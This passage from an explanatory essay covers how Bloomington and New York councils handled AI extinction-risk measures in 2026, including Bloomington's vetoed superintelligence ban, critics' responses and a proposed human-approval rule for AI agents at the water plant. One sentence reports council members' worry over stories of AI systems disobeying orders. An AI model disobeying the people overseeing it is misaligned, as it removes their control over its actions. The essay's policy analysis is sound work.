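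Cate called the ordinance "well intentioned, but likely to accomplish virtually nothing". He agrees that AI poses serious risks and needs regulation, and wants the city to start with things it controls, such as a privacy ombudsman, rules for cameras over the roads, and guidance for staff who buy digital technology. He was a little unfair to the council, which had just dealt with some of the cameras. A resident, Peter Dorfman, had similarly proposed in 2023 that the city refuse to use hiring algorithms trained on discriminatory data.

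Rollo's strategy has precedents, but most involve rules that worked locally first. Seattle's AI guidelines influenced Washington state law, and state legislators could see a city government following them. The data-centre ballot measures changed what companies could build in each place. Bloomington's ban gives state legislators no experience to learn from, because there is nothing yet to use it on.

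The strategy also needs other cities to pass similar bans. Indiana Public Media says Bloomington may be the first to pass one, and neither it nor WBIW names another. The veto makes imitation harder, since other councils would now be copying a law that Bloomington never adopted. Even if many cities passed such laws, the result might not be what Rollo hopes for. Companies facing hundreds of local definitions of superintelligence would have good reason to ask Congress for one national rule that overrides them, which would achieve his aim only if it were strict.

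The ban got more attention than the resolution had. It made national news and started arguments among people who follow AI, some of whom praised the city for acting when nobody else would. But much of the attention was mockery. Cate said that everyone he had sent the articles to laughed out loud. The ridicule seems to have been less about extinction than about a city of Bloomington's size claiming to forbid it, since the June resolution had stated the same fear in stronger language and had drawn no such reaction.

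The city could limit a revised ordinance to its own systems. RedState points out that Bloomington already decides who has a login at the water plant and what they can install there. A rule requiring human approval before an AI agent runs the plant would be easy to define and enforce, and the city would not have to monitor residents. Like Alder Creek's approval rule, it would protect the water supply without affecting the development of superintelligence.

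### What else was happening in 2026

Besides the warnings, the councils had many other reasons to worry about AI in 2026. By the autumn, council members in both cities would have known about the July attack and Coxon's resignation from the national news, whether or not anyone testified. Rollo told Indiana Public Media that recent stories of AI systems disobeying orders worried him.

To separate the effect of the testimony from the effect of the news, a researcher would need to compare the city with a similar one, such as another university city, where council members read the same headlines but had no sponsor like Rollo and heard no witnesses. No one has studied such a city. The closest comparison is Bloomington in 2023, which suggests that the same message can fail or succeed depending on who sits on the council, what AI can do by then, and whether the largest local employer objects.

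The politicians who led these efforts did not need persuading either. Rollo had held his view for at least three years, and Menin had her bills ready before the witnesses spoke. In both cities the experts supplied arguments and publicity to someone who had already decided to act. That helped, but most advocates in a place like Alder Creek would have to persuade an official who has never thought about the subject.

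Still, both councils took up the subject of extinction, contrary to the strongest prediction against direct warnings, that local politicians would simply refuse to discuss it. Nine council members in Bloomington voted for a resolution with "existential risk" in its title, and all 51 in New York were called to a hearing on the subject. The resistance came later and concerned the city's powers, the cost to its economy and the privacy of its residents. It is unclear how typical this is, because councils that hear the warning and move on to the next item rarely make the news.
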